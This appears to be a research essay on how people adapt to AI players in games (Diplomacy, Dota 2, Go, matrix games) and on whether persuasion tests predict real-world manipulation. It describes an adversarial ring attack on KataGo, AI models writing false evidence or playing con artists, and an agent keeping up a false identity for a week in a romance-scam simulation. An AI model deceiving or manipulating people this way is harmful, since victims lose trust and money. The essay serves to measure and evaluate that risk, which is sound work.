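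Before the second day's games, the students filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which the researchers used to make the bots more convincing. The bots' messages became more like the students', but the students still got better at finding the bots. The share of their votes that went to bots rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second. Random votes in the opening round would have been right 60% of the time, since three of each student's five possible targets were bots. Each student could also easily recognise the bot that claimed to be them.

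A simple comparison of the two days gives a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence of improvement. Schumacher and colleagues also fitted a model to 215 individual votes. They describe it as a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct vote:

log[p/(1 − p)] = 0.467 + 0.415 × day + 0.190 × round − 0.222 × day × round + …

Here p is the probability of a correct vote, and "day" is 0 on the first day and 1 on the second. The remaining terms cover the number of players left in the game and each student's general ability. At the start of a game, the odds of a correct vote were about 1.5 times as high on the second day (e^0.415 = 1.51, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1). The negative last coefficient shrinks this advantage each round, and after two rounds it is gone. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the students remembered on the second day what they had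 needed several rounds to learn on the first.

The figure of 1.5 may be wrong, however. In a logistic regression on 215 votes, the standard error of the first coefficient can't be smaller than 2/√215, or 0.136, but the paper reports 0.107. The coefficients also imply that only about 70% of votes on the second day were correct, when the actual share was 86.7%. If they are changes in probability instead of log-odds, they imply 82% to 85%, which is much closer. Calculated from the raw accuracies, without the model, the odds of a correct vote were about 1.7 times as high on the second day. Either way, the students discussed their votes, so the 215 votes provide less evidence than 215 independent judgments would.

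The students' messages are better evidence of what they learned. In a sample of messages, the share that used information the bots lacked rose from 3.0% to 15.4%, the share that coordinated votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%, and the share that was irrelevant fell from 37.7% to 9.0%. One student asked what colour the wall was, and also asked how many people were in the chat, because the bots answered six when the students knew that only three players were human. Another asked for a player's full last name, and another told everyone not to answer questions, which would expose bots that kept answering.

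The drop in irrelevant messages probably means that the students had learned how to play. They also seem to have learned how to detect bots, since the question about the wall was aimed specifically at bots. The study had no group that played for the first time on the second day, so it can't measure how much each kind of learning contributed. The bots probably hadn't become easier to find, since two researchers who read the full transcripts identified them about equally well on both days (91.9% and 92.3%).

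Some of these tricks work only for people who share a room. Players in an online league would need other questions, which they may find. People who had already played against Cicero identified it better than newcomers did, but this may be because keener players are more likely to return.

### Finding a weakness

Once players can recognise a program, they can look for ways to beat it. In 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2019) then announced that anyone could play the program for four days, to find out how far people could exploit it or reliably beat it. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI switched off the program's learning for the event, so only the people could adapt.

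*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. This counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. Most of the teams that quit were probably losing, although some quit before the main game had begun. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, and the human win rate rises from 0.6% to 1.0%.

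Only 29 teams beat the program, and they won 42 games between them. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of these. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but these totals allow for only two such teams. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team with ten wins consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once.

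Ten wins can't be luck when the average team wins about one completed game in a hundred. They are good evidence that the team had a strategy that worked against OpenAI Five, but not that it learned the strategy by playing the program. The team may have been exceptional and always played this way. The order of its wins and losses would help to show whether it was learning, because a team that was learning should have lost more often at first.

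Players can also learn from games they weren't in. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, about six hours into the event. It quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses but found no easy exploit. A team playing its first game on the last day could therefore have known far more about the program than a team playing its fifth on the first day.

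The board game Go offers a clearer case of people learning to exploit a program's weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It exploited a single weakness by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture.

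Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied records of these games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that his team had not built. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same attack against several other top programs.

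As far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019. A long record against people is therefore weak evidence that a program can't be exploited. A program found the weakness, but people could use it once they had seen it. A single rating for each player also can't predict all the results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

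Neither Dota 2 nor Go involves persuading an opponent, so these cases only suggest what might happen in a game of negotiation. One hint comes from Markus Zijlstra, who recalled that Cicero's excuses worked only if it didn't keep using them on the same person.

### Learning to work with it

Repeated meetings can also help people cooperate. Two people who often talk about the same things soon develop a shorthand, and Diplomacy allies may do the same with a plan they have used before. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people can build a shorthand with GPT-5. Two partners saw the same ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. In each round, one described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. They played 50 rounds, swapping roles each time, so each figure came up five times. The researchers didn't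 tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first and last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 and 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 and 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | last ten: about 30 |

Pairs of people quickly settled on short names. Copies of GPT-5 kept their long descriptions but almost stopped making mistakes. Mixed pairs improved too, but after 50 rounds they were still less accurate than two people had been in their first ten.

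Part of the problem was that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were mainly analogies, such as "the ice skater". In GPT-5 pairs only 5% were, and the rest mostly listed shapes and positions, with or without an analogy. In all combinations but one, players reused more of their previous wording if their partner had understood it. The exception was when GPT-5 described figures to a person, where the partner's understanding made no clear difference to how much wording GPT-5 reused. In the examples Jones and colleagues give, people proposed short names and GPT-5 didn't adopt them.

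In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in its games with people were then as short as those of human pairs, and it reused successful wording. Accuracy improved somewhat but remained well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways, and that the ability to form conventions therefore belongs to a pair rather than an individual.

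Distrust of machines probably doesn't explain the gap. In the second experiment, 59% of the people who played with the more humanlike GPT-5 thought it was human, yet their accuracy still lagged. Dropout is a more serious concern, since 59 of the 168 recruits in the first experiment didn't finish. If either person in a human pair disconnected, the study lost both, while a mixed pair had only one person who could leave. The human pairs that finished may therefore have been unusually committed, but dropout probably can't explain all of a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

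The results may not carry over fully to Diplomacy, where every region already has a name and the rules limit what players can propose. A program could still fail to understand an ally who asks for "the same as last time". Such problems have little time to matter in short games, so a program's score from a first meeting could overstate how good an ally it would be over a season.

### Ten rounds with a language model

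People may also treat a program differently from the start. In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player economic games when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. Repeated play could reduce or reinforce this initial reserve, depending on what the program does.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had 195 people play ten rounds each of two matrix games with GPT-4. The first game, Battle of the Sexes, has two options, and neither player scores unless both choose the same one. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other does the reverse. People often take turns getting the higher score, which gives each player an average of 8.5 points per round.

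In tests against simple programs, GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option even when its opponent took turns, so their choices matched only half the time. From the fifth round it could correctly predict the opponent's alternation, but it didn't act on this. A person who keeps taking turns with such a partner averages 3.5 points per round, while one who always chooses the partner's favourite gets 7. A human player's score could therefore double during the game, which might look like growing cooperation when the person has only learned that the program doesn't change its choice.

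For one group of participants, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In Battle of the Sexes, these participants scored 0.74 points more per round than those who played GPT-4 without this step, and they chose the same option as GPT-4 more often. They were also more likely to think their partner was human.

The second game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 8 points, and if both defect, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 started by cooperating, but once the other player defected, it never cooperated again. Over ten rounds, a program that always cooperated scored 80, and one that always defected scored 55. A program that defected once and then cooperated scored 10. A person who knew this about GPT-4 could cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last and score 82. When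 GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own, there was slightly more mutual cooperation in this game, but participants' scores didn't clearly change.

Each participant played each game only once, so the experiment can't show whether people would use such knowledge in a second meeting. Its main results are averages over all ten rounds, and they compare two versions of GPT-4 more directly than they measure how people changed.

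People may have an advantage when an opponent changes its behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, in which the researchers changed an opponent's strategy mid-game. Language models adapted, but people did so about 24.5 rounds sooner. In the rock-paper-scissors study described earlier, three of the four models were better than people at exploiting opponents with fixed patterns. If both findings hold in live mixed games, a person could do well by behaving predictably for a while and then switching.

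### Separating learning from dropout

To measure adaptation, researchers need to record how often each person has met the program before and compare people with their own earlier results. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether player i identified the program in their kth game, a suitable model is

log[pᵢₖ/(1 − pᵢₖ)] = α + uᵢ + β·mᵢₖ + γ·gᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of success, mᵢₖ is the number of earlier games in which the player met the program, and gᵢₖ is the number of earlier games of any kind. The constant α is the general starting level, and uᵢ is how far player i starts above or below it. Each earlier meeting multiplies the odds of success by e^β, in addition to the effect γ of general practice.

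Separating β from γ requires some games without the program. Otherwise, a player's number of games always equals their number of meetings with the program. Seating the program in randomly chosen games solves this and prevents keen players from seeking it out.

The outcome researchers choose determines which kind of learning β measures. To study spotting, they should count false accusations as well as correct ones. For exploitation, they could use a player's score against the program minus their score against people. For cooperation, they could use the points the player and the program gain together.

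Leaving out uᵢ can make players appear to learn when they don't. Suppose 100 people play a program and none of them improve. Fifty are strong players who identify it 70% of the time, and fifty are weak players who identify it 40% of the time. The weak players gradually quit, while all the strong ones stay.

| Meeting | Strong players | Weak players | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 55% |
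| Second | 50 | 25 | 60% |
| Third | 50 | 10 | 65% |
| Fourth | 50 | 0 | 70% |

The average rises by five percentage points per meeting, as it would if people were learning. A model with a term for each player would show no improvement, because nobody's own success rate changed. The same problem could affect any league where better players are more likely to return.

Player terms may not remove all of the bias. Researchers often treat them as random draws unrelated to how many games a person plays, and in this example that assumption is false. Estimating each player's level separately avoids the assumption but requires several games per person.

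Comparing each player's earlier and later games can still mislead if players quit after their first score of zero. They end on their worst game, so they seem to have got worse even if their skill never changed. Agreeing on the number of games in advance is a better remedy, provided that people keep to it.

League scores are also a noisy way to detect learning. Suppose 40 people each meet a Diplomacy program five times, and their scores vary by about 16 percentage points from game to game, roughly the spread among Cicero's one-game opponents. If the results were independent, the standard error of the average change per meeting would be

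16/√(40 × 10) = 0.8 points

where 10 is the sum of the squared distances of the five meetings from the middle one. A change would have to be about 1.6 points per meeting to stand out, or more than 6 points from the first meeting to the fifth. That is half of the 12.4% that Cicero's opponents averaged. Researchers could probably detect learning sooner by recording players' guesses and plans as well as their scores.

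### When the program changes too

Developers can respond to what players discover. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacking program's win rate fell steadily, and it eventually lost all 50 games against a newer version of KataGo that searched only lightly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks. It won 47% of 400 games against that newer version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

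A test soon after an update could seem to show that a developer has fixed a weakness when opponents only need time to adjust. For a live mixed game, researchers could randomly assign newcomers and returning players to the old or the new version. Comparing newcomers' results on the two versions would show how much the program itself had changed. If the new version lowered returning players' results more than newcomers', some of what the returning players had learned no longer worked. Testing them again several games later would show whether they had found new tactics that did.

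A program that remembers its opponents creates another problem, because each person then faces a slightly different program. Akata and colleagues avoided this by resetting GPT-4 between games. Cicero couldn't recognise returning opponents either, since the league was anonymous. In the later disclosed games, people lied to Cicero more than to each other, possibly because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

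Giving the program memory of earlier games could change that calculation. If GPT-4 kept defecting against anyone who had defected in an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a person who defected in the first game could earn at most 5 points per round in the second, compared with 8 if both players had kept cooperating. A program with memory could also learn which people keep their promises and which excuses they accept. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly choose which returning players face a program that has a record of their earlier games.

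## Whether game results forecast persuasion and manipulation elsewhere

Much of the interest in these games comes from what they might show about how well AI systems can persuade or manipulate voters, donors or targets of fraud. To forecast this from game scores, we have to assume that the scores reflect persuasion rather than tactics or other players' mistakes. We also have to assume that persuasion in the game draws on the same ability as persuasion outside it, and that the people and stakes are similar enough for that ability to have similar effects.

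Results from Diplomacy give some reason to doubt that a game score reflects persuasion. Cicero won most of the games in which its presence was disclosed, but its suggestions changed people's plans only about half as often as human suggestions did. Passing as human doesn't demonstrate persuasion either, since people can believe they are talking to a person and still ignore that person's requests.

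If two tests draw on the same ability, they should rank the same AI systems in roughly the same order. How closely the rankings agree is called the tests' convergent validity. Low agreement means that at least one test is measuring something other than persuasion, but high agreement wouldn't prove that both measure persuasion, because both could be measuring general intelligence. External validity is separate, and checking it requires outcomes from outside the game.

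### A task that o3 failed until its targets were human

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares people with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in the MindGames persuasion task. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as safety or the speed of development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

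Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal. The other two would lead it to a different one, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, succeeds with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The probability peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6.

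Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to find out by asking in the "hidden" condition. In the first experiment, the target was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and changed its choice only in response to facts. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them. In the third, they used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

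| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

People did far better than o3 when the target was a bot with hidden values. With human targets, o3 was slightly ahead in the hidden condition, though both differences could be due to chance. It was clearly ahead in the revealed condition. A developer who had run only the hidden-values test with the bot would have concluded that o3 was much worse at persuasion than an ordinary online worker.

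The hidden condition with the bot is the best controlled part of the study, because a persuader could hardly succeed there without finding out what the target knew and wanted. Human targets made this much easier by volunteering what they cared about. In the second experiment, o3 asked about its target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game in the hidden condition, but disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders.

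Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same messages as the human targets. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, it would have accepted the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while people often agreed to the persuader's. This doesn't show that people were gullible, because their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been. The controlled test therefore underpredicted o3's influence on people, but much of that influence was harmless.

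The researchers kept only 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. They discarded most of the others because the targets' initial choices didn't match their values. Targets made those choices before any messages, so the exclusions can't reflect the persuader's skill, but they may have removed people who were confused or careless and perhaps easier to persuade. The 94% figure comes from just 18 games. Even so, o3 went from 23 points behind people to level or ahead, a change too large to dismiss.

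### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) directly checked whether persuasion tests agree with one another (convergent validity). It ran nine published tests on fifteen language models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In some tests the model argued openly. For example, it tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat or to make a written argument more convincing. In others it had to manipulate, for example by writing false evidence or playing a con artist. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the person to be persuaded whenever a test needed one.

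They measured agreement between two tests with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tests. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and close to zero on average if they are unrelated.

This rank correlation, ρ, is unstable when there are few models. Suppose two tests rank five models identically, and the models in first and fifth place then trade places in one of them. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.6. With fifteen models, the same swap lowers it only to 0.94. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of ρ is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.5 for five. With five models, only an identical or exactly reversed order is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

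Testing closely matched models adds to the problem. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with some random error. The correlation between their scores should then be about

r = V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true abilities and E is the variance of the error. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has one of 5, r is 100/125, or 0.8. If the abilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points, r is 9/34, or about 0.26. Two perfectly good tests can therefore seem to disagree because the models barely differ.

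Dementaviciute and colleagues chose models of very different abilities and ran each test enough times to limit measurement error. Eight of the nine tests gave consistent results, but their rankings of the models agreed only weakly. The average correlation between tests was 0.25, far below the 0.7 that the researchers cite as a common benchmark for tests of the same ability. Correcting for the remaining error raised it only to 0.29.

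The little agreement between tests came mainly from the weaker models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and zero among the five most capable. Five models is a very small sample, so the true agreement may be higher. But a regulator trying to identify the most persuasive leading model would currently get a different result from almost every test.

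Part of the disagreement comes from models refusing to play. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two in four of the five tests of open persuasion and among the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game in one of the manipulation tests, and the researchers scored these refusals as zero. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Some refusals are harder to notice. In the test that requires false evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If corrections persuade nobody, its overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that complied 88% of the time and persuaded at the median rate would score 55%. The overall score would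 therefore understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to persuade, because the model was often unwilling to support the false claim. The 91% could overstate that ability, since the model may have avoided supporting the claims that were hardest to defend.

General ability explains some of the remaining agreement between tests. Scores on the test about eating less meat and one about subjective opinions had a correlation of 0.56, but this disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the scores that two general benchmarks could predict. The average correlation across all eight tests fell to 0.15.

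The researchers left social deduction games out of the nine tests because a model's result in those games depends on which other models are playing. They have no direct evidence on whether a ranking from Mafia or Avalon would match the ranking from any of the nine tests. Every target was also a language model, so the tests could all agree and still fail to predict how well a model persuades or manipulates people.

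Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried one of the same tasks on people. In MakeMePay, a game OpenAI devised, a model plays a con artist who asks for money. Of the 274 participants, some faced ChatGPT-4o as this con artist, some as a fundraiser for Save the Children, and some as a booking assistant that promoted particular hotels. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that someone paid the con artist were 0.15 times the odds that someone donated to the charity. If half of those who faced the fundraiser had donated, about 13% of those who faced the con artist would have paid.

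So one model's success can vary several-fold with the request, even in similar short chats. The amounts people paid are less informative. Among those who agreed, the average ranged from $43 to $72 across groups, which is hard to believe as real spending by people who earned $12 an hour for taking part.

### Political arguments and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on persuasion outside games. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with a person or an AI model, without knowing which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

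The models raised agreement by about 13 percentage points more than the control conversation did. The researchers went to unusual lengths to find people who could match this:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
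| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place, but this did not clearly make them more persuasive. After the researchers shrank the individual estimates towards their group's mean, no human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

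The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

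This is a good reason to doubt that the usual games measure the same ability. In the Mafia games, the agent's messages averaged about 11 words. In Diplomacy, Cicero had five minutes to talk to six players about a map that everyone could see, so it could seldom support a proposal with new facts. These games leave little room for the long, factual messages that helped the AI win political arguments. But Cicero was a much smaller and older system, so its weak persuasion doesn't by itself show that Diplomacy is a poor test.

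In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of about 15 pence is much more certain.

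In the researchers' earlier work, the fact-heavy style that changed opinions best was less effective at getting people to act, so they used a different prompt for this experiment. They also cite evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A test could therefore forecast changes in opinion well but not donations.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The remaining effects are small, but a single 14-minute chat with a stranger rarely changes anyone's politics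 for long, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

All of these people had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour. The results show how persuasive the models are once someone is willing to read and reply, but not how many people would be willing if a chatbot contacted them unexpectedly.

### From a headline to 22 people

Romance scams are closer to what people fear from manipulative AI. VICE reported that 46% of participants in a study downloaded an app for a chatbot, and only 18% did so for a human scammer (Prada, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*). The article draws on a longer one in WIRED, which says the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). The research paper, *Love, Lies, and Language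 Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), describes these people as university staff with six hours of training who took part during their normal working hours.

The 22 participants thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted with two partners on WhatsApp, one of which was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners had false life stories and followed an agenda the researchers took from real scammers' handbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. The agent added typos and delays and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

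Participants rated their trust in the agent at 3.78 out of 5 and in their human partner at 3.31, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). They also sent most of their messages to the agent. Only one participant worked out unaided that the agent was an AI. Once they knew that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 could identify which one.

The app figures are much weaker evidence. Of the 22 participants, ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the human partner's. Since everyone had both partners, the right comparison counts only the people who agreed to one request but not the other. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, six people favoured the agent and none favoured the human, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four and the p-value is 0.18. Any overlap of fewer than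 four people gives a p-value above 0.05, and Gressel and colleagues don't report how many people installed both.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, and the agent asked participants to try a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it claimed to have written. People may be more willing to help a friend with a project than to try a game. The researchers explain that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. However, the researchers could have swapped the requests for half of the participants.

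Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, partly from lack of time or interest, so those who remained may have enjoyed chatting with strangers more than most people do. The human partners also had far less reason to try hard than the debaters, who were competing for a £1,000 prize, and even less than real scammers.

The study is good evidence that a language model could keep up a false identity for a week and win people's trust, but only weak evidence that the model could exploit that trust better than a person could. The researchers measured nothing after the seventh day, so we don't know how long the trust would have lasted.

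Their interviews with 145 people who had worked in the scam industry suggest that the first of these abilities may matter more. In one division they studied, 87% of the staff found victims and built relationships with them, and senior staff then took over to get the money. An AI system could do most of this work without asking for a payment. Insiders reported that no group had automated the whole process, mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than the software. The amount of harm therefore depends on labour costs, which no game can forecast, as well as on how persuasive the models are.

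### What changes outside the game

| | Cicero's Diplomacy league | Scam simulation | Real romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to deception | Players expect lies about moves, but did not know about the program | Participants learned of the deception afterwards | None |
| Stakes | League points | Installing a harmless app | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Duration | Up to two hours | Seven days | Weeks or months |
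| Identity | Hidden usernames | Invented life story | Invented life story with photos, sometimes deepfake video |
| Personal data | Software removed it | Whatever participants shared during the week | Job, family, daily routine and investments, collected from the start |

Diplomacy players expect lies, so a lie that fails against them might work on someone who has no reason to expect one. But players also have to deal with each other to play the game, whereas the target of a scam can block the scammer.

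Higher stakes should make people more careful. Installing an app or giving away part of a £1 bonus risks very little, and someone who agrees to either may still refuse to invest their savings. But scammers often start with a small investment and let the victim withdraw the supposed profits, so a low-stakes test may resemble the start of a fraud more than its end.

More time gives a program more chances to build trust and to make mistakes. In the week-long study, the agent forgot a participant's name and introduced itself twice, and people accepted its excuses. A program with more time can also learn more about a person. Cicero couldn't use anything about its opponents' lives, while scammers try to find out within the first few conversations whether someone is lonely and has money.

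Scale is what separates a program most clearly from a human persuader. The number of people it affects is roughly

people contacted × share who engage × share persuaded

A game or a paid experiment measures at most how persuasive a program is with people who engage with it. A program that persuades half as often as a person but contacts a hundred times as many people would persuade fifty times as many, if the same share of them engaged. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that, in mass persuasion, messages tend to differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

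### Too low or too high?

There is a good case that games understate the danger. They favour short messages, give players reasons to be suspicious, and deprive a program of personal information and outside facts. MindGames shows that a model can fail a demanding test of social reasoning and still influence people, because people help it. A safety-trained model may also refuse to deceive in a test but do harmless-looking work, such as friendly conversation, that someone else uses in a fraud.

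Games may overstate how well a model would persuade or manipulate people elsewhere, partly because players pay more attention. They have set aside an evening to negotiate, and everyone in these studies had agreed to read what the program wrote. Outside games, most people ignore messages from strangers. The stakes in games are also low, the rules protect players from lasting harm, and a player who gives in may only be making a sensible move. Bao (2026) argues in *ElecTwit* that games such as Among Us are too unrealistic to show how models would behave in the world. Bao instead simulates an election on social media, but the voters are also language models, so the simulation can't show how people would respond either.

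The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The evidence suggests that games are more likely to understate than overstate the share of engaged people a model can persuade. The models in the political experiments beat world-class debaters, which few people would have predicted from Mafia or Diplomacy results. But a game result could easily far overstate the share of the public a model would affect, because it leaves out everyone who never replies. We don't know the size of either error, since none of these studies tested the same model in both a live mixed game and an experiment outside it.

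### What developers and governments test

Developers already use persuasion games to make decisions about safety. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a model tries to get money from another model that has $100 to give away. In its MakeMeSay, a model has to get another one to use a secret codeword without realising that it is the codeword. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that OpenAI listed both games under persuasion in its 2024 report on its o1 model. In their own comparison, most tests of open persuasion ranked the models roughly by general ability, but MakeMePay did not.

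The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the most capable models to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind's safety framework also covers manipulation. If a developer can choose its test, weak agreement between tests becomes a practical problem, because a model that looks harmless in one test might rank as the most manipulative in another.

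Anthropic told Greenberg that before every launch it tests how Claude handles romance scams, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations. This test measures whether the model goes along with a scam, so it gives little evidence of how persuasive the model would be if it did. The scam researchers replied that the figure probably applies to conversations that include the request for money. The friendly weeks before that request are much harder to recognise as part of a fraud. When the researchers ran several commercial moderation tools on 250 artificial conversations from those early stages, the tools correctly identified none of them.

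Governments have been more willing to test persuasion on people. The UK AI Security Institute supported the political and donation experiments, and several of its researchers took part. These experiments come closer to the outcomes that matter than any game between models, but the main ones took seven months, and developers release new models more often than that. The institute also doesn't share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

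A developer that wants to know what a model could do if misused should test a version without its final safety training, then measure how often the released version refuses. A single score mixes capability with refusal, so it can fall from one model to the next because the newer model refuses more, even if that model is better at manipulation.

### How to test the forecast itself

To find out whether games forecast persuasion elsewhere, researchers would have to test the same models in both settings and publish their predictions before anyone collected the outcomes outside the games. They could first have each model play short games with people, such as MindGames with human targets and Mafia with one AI player in a fixed role. They would then predict the size of each model's effect outside the games, with a margin of error. Predicting only the models' order would be too easy if a few weak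 models always came last.

The outcomes should include opinions on policy, donations of real money, and whether people agree to a harmless request at the end of a week-long conversation. Different people should take part in each stage, and researchers should contact them again after six months. At least one outcome should come from a setting where people are free to ignore the AI. For example, a charity that already texts its supporters could tell them that some messages come from AI, assign the models at random, and include everyone it contacted in the results, even those who never replied.

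The number of models matters most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between game scores and outcomes, researchers would need about 20 models, or about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. The models should also range widely in ability, because even a good forecast would look bad if they were closely matched.

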